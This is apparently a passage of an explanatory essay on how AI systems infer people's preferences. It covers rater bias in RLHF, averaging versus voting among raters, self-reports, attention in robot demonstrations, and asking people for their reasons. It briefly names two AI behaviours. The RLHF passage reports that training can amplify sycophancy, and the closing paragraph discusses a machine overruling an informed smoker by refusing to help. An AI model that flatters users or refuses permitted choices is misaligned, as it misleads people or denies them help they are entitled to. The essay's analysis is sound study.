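Developers often combine the judgements of many raters, which removes errors that differ randomly from one rater to the next but not errors they share. If every rater overlooks half the pressure on the reluctant worker, their average settles at +0.5, and adding raters only increases the system's confidence in that figure. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that even without noise from limited samples, a systematic bias among raters ends up in a chatbot's learned reward. Training the chatbot to score highly on that reward can then amplify the bias.

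When raters project their own preferences onto users, averaging their verdicts can produce a preference that nobody holds. Suppose that 80 per cent of a panel have a preference of +1 and 20 per cent have −1, and that each rater assumes everyone shares their own. The average verdict on any user is then 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6. If users have the same mix of tastes as the panel, averaging still halves the mean squared error, from 1.28 to 0.64, compared with asking one rater at random. But the estimate is off by 0.4 for users in the majority and 1.6 for those in the minority.

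The figure of +0.6 is the correct average for such a population, so a representative panel gives a good prior about people in general. That prior shouldn't be treated as knowledge of a particular user. Averaging doesn't remove the error when raters project their own knowledge onto others. If every rater knows that the chocolate has moved, the whole panel will misread the woman at the cupboard. A designer would do better to recruit a few raters who know only what she knew.

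For accidents, voting works better than averaging. Eisenkoeck's hurried participants called 22 per cent of likely accidents deliberate. If such mistakes were independent between raters, a majority vote among five raters would be wrong about 7 per cent of the time. The mistakes are probably not independent, because some accidents look deliberate to almost everyone.

### Asking the actor

The actor knows things about herself that no panel can observe, but what she says is also behaviour. *Inside you are many wolves* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of polite speech that treats it this way. A speaker commenting on a friend's terrible cake considers how well her words inform him, how they will make him feel, and how honest and kind she will seem. The model scores each possible remark by a weighted sum of these three considerations, and the probability of her making a remark rises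 exponentially with its score. This is the noisy-choice formula with sentences as actions, so a listener can use it in the same way to infer the speaker's weights from what she says.

Suppose workers who don't mind overtime say so 95 per cent of the time, whoever asks. Workers who do mind tell their manager they don't 70 per cent of the time, but say so in an anonymous survey only 15 per cent of the time. If the two kinds of worker are equally common, a worker who says "I don't mind" is 58 per cent likely to mean it when he is talking to his manager, and 86 per cent likely to mean it in the survey. A system that takes what he tells his manager at face value shows correspondence bias about speech.

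Sincere self-reports can be wrong. Sherman's students presumably meant it when they wrongly predicted that they would refuse to write the essay. If Armstrong is right that people interpret themselves with the same module they use on others, their self-reports may also contain some of the same mistakes. A man who has given in to pressure for years may conclude, as an observer would, that he must like the work. His agreement with the observer would then be weaker evidence that he likes it than it seems.

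People also leave out what they weren't thinking about. Someone who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee may concentrate on not spilling it and pass over a laptop. A robot that assumes she was equally attentive to everything will infer that she doesn't care about the laptop. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) has the robot request further demonstrations aimed at what it may have misunderstood. The method assumes that her preferences stay the same between the two sets of demonstrations but her attention changes, so neglecting something the first time is weaker evidence that she doesn't care about it.

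No one can be asked about every preference, so some have to be inferred. De Font-Reaulx points out that he has never had occasion to show that he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, yet anyone could infer it from his interest in staying healthy. He argues that many preferences serve more basic ones like this. Asking why someone wants something is therefore often more useful than asking whether she wants it. A machine that knows only that a woman had a vaccination might book her another, but if it also knows she had it to avoid flu, it can predict that she would skip it if it didn't work.

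Asking for reasons can also reveal that a preference rests on a mistake. De Font-Reaulx describes a man who smokes only because he wrongly believes smoking hardly affects his health, and asks whether a machine should help him do what he wants or what he would want if he knew the truth. The machine can first tell him the truth. If he believes it and still wants a cigarette, ignorance no longer explains his choice, and a machine that refuses to help is overruling him.
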